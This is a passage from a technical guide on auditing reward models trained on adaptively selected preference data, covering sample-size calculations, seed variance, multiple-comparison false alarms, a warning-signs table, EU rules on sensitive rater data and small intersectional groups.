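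Fitted weights are easy to compare in a linear reward model because each weight belongs to a named feature. In the brevity example, with 1,000 answers in each set, the adaptive estimate of −0.17 and the control estimate of +0.50 differ by about seven standard errors. A neural network's parameters don't correspond to named features, so the developer can instead label how the two responses in each slice pair differ in caution, length and warmth, then fit a small regression from these labels to each network's predicted preferences. Ratios such as caution to length are safer to compare than the raw weights, since one network may produce larger scores overall.

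A single training run can be misleading. When Oh and colleagues trained a Gemma model on random pairs with a safety reward model as the judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 15.9. Even if the standard deviation were only one point, a comparison of five runs per method could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more. Repeating the training with new seeds also doesn't reveal how much the result depends on which questions the selection rule happened to pick. To measure that, the developer would have to repeat the data collection, at least in simulation.

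### How many answers the audit needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference between 70 per cent accuracy for one group and 65 per cent for another. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The number of answers per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a ten-point gap, between 70 and 60 per cent, takes about 350 answers per group, while detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about 5,400. At 1,370 answers per group, 14 groups require more than 19,000 in total.

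The formula assumes independent answers. If each rater gives ten answers and the model's success has a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same rater, the required number of answers rises by 45 per cent to about 2,000.

Comparing the adaptive and control models within one group takes fewer answers, because both models are tested on the same answers and the comparison depends only on those that exactly one model gets right. If the control model alone is right on 10 per cent of answers and the adaptive model alone on 5 per cent, about 470 answers are enough to detect the difference.

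Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for testing even where it doesn't help training, because a model can't overfit to test data once training is finished. A developer can then choose test pairs adaptively and weight the results to correct for that selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to models of up to 70 billion parameters, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also aims for an unbiased estimate from few labels. However, these methods choose test items to estimate overall error, and the same items may be poor for comparing small groups. A random sample is less efficient but suits many comparisons.

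Testing many groups creates false alarms. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited models that score the appeal of images, using pictures of people from seven populations. For one model, the largest of the 21 differences between populations looked significant (p = 0.014), but a joint test of all seven was not significant (p = 0.422). Comparing fourteen rater groups would involve 91 pairs, of which four or five would look significant by chance at the 0.05 level. The developer should run a joint test first and decide in advance which pairs to examine.

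### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A preference dimension has opposite signs in the adaptive and control models | Regions with different preferences share one weight, and selection changed their mix | Add a term for the region, or weight the answers back to the target mix |
| Average accuracy rises but one group's falls | The rule asks that group too little, or the model can't represent its preferences | Set a minimum share for the group and add a term for the rater or group |
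| Both models do badly for the same group | Inconsistent answers, poor translations or other faults in the questions | Ask some questions twice and run DIF tests |
| The effective sample size is far below the number of answers | The rule rarely picks some kinds of pairs | Increase the random share, soften the rule or use broader categories for the weights |
| Weighting hardly changes the fit, but the adaptive and control models differ | The network fits its training data too closely for weights to matter | Stop training earlier, or leave out some of the over-represented answers |
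| Most errors involve a few prompts or their near-copies | The rule keeps returning to the same material | Cap the number of questions per prompt |
| Results vary more between seeds than between methods | Too few answers or runs | Collect more before changing the pipeline |

Leaving out answers can rebalance the data, but it loses more information than weighting. In the brevity example, the developer could keep all 500 factual answers and a random 125 of the emotional ones. That restores the 80 to 20 split but leaves 625 answers, compared with an effective sample size of 735 under weighting.

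A developer who uses the slice to choose between remedies, or to tune the settings of a rule such as R-IDeA, is in effect training on it, so the final check needs a new random sample of answers.

### Groups an audit can miss

A breakdown by group requires knowing each rater's group. Raters may decline to say, and the law may restrict asking. The European Union gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions and health, among other things. An amendment to its AI Act that took effect in July 2026 allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider of a high-risk system must show that this is strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also limit reuse of the data and delete them once it has corrected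 the bias. A developer who deletes the labels can't rerun the breakdown later, so it would help to plan the comparisons in advance and keep the aggregate results.

Without group labels, the developer can still compare the model's accuracy across raters, using only an anonymous code for each person. But the tenth of raters with the lowest accuracy will score low partly by chance. If the model is 70 per cent accurate for every rater and each gives 20 test answers, the lowest tenth will still average about 52 per cent. The control model's lowest tenth provides a baseline, because chance affects it in the same way.

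Combining characteristics quickly produces groups that are too small to test. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that n yes-or-no characteristics define 2ⁿ groups. Five characteristics define 32 groups, which would need nearly 44,000 answers at 1,370 per group. With 25 answers from a group, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be to be detectable in a group of a given size. If the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, two errors in two answers would happen by chance 9 per cent of the time, so a group with two answers can never provide significant evidence at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

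*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a partial solution by estimating all the groups together, so that results for older women, for example, draw on those for other women and other older people. The paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such a method is least reliable when a small group differs from the others in a way that its separate characteristics don't predict.

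Even a random slice represents only the pool it was drawn from. If nearly all the raters are young contractors, the slice will mostly reflect their preferences, and the adaptive and control models may make similar predictions that are wrong about what older users want. Weighting the few older raters more heavily helps only if they resemble the older people who will use the product. If the pool has no older raters, the developer has to recruit some to find out what older users prefer.
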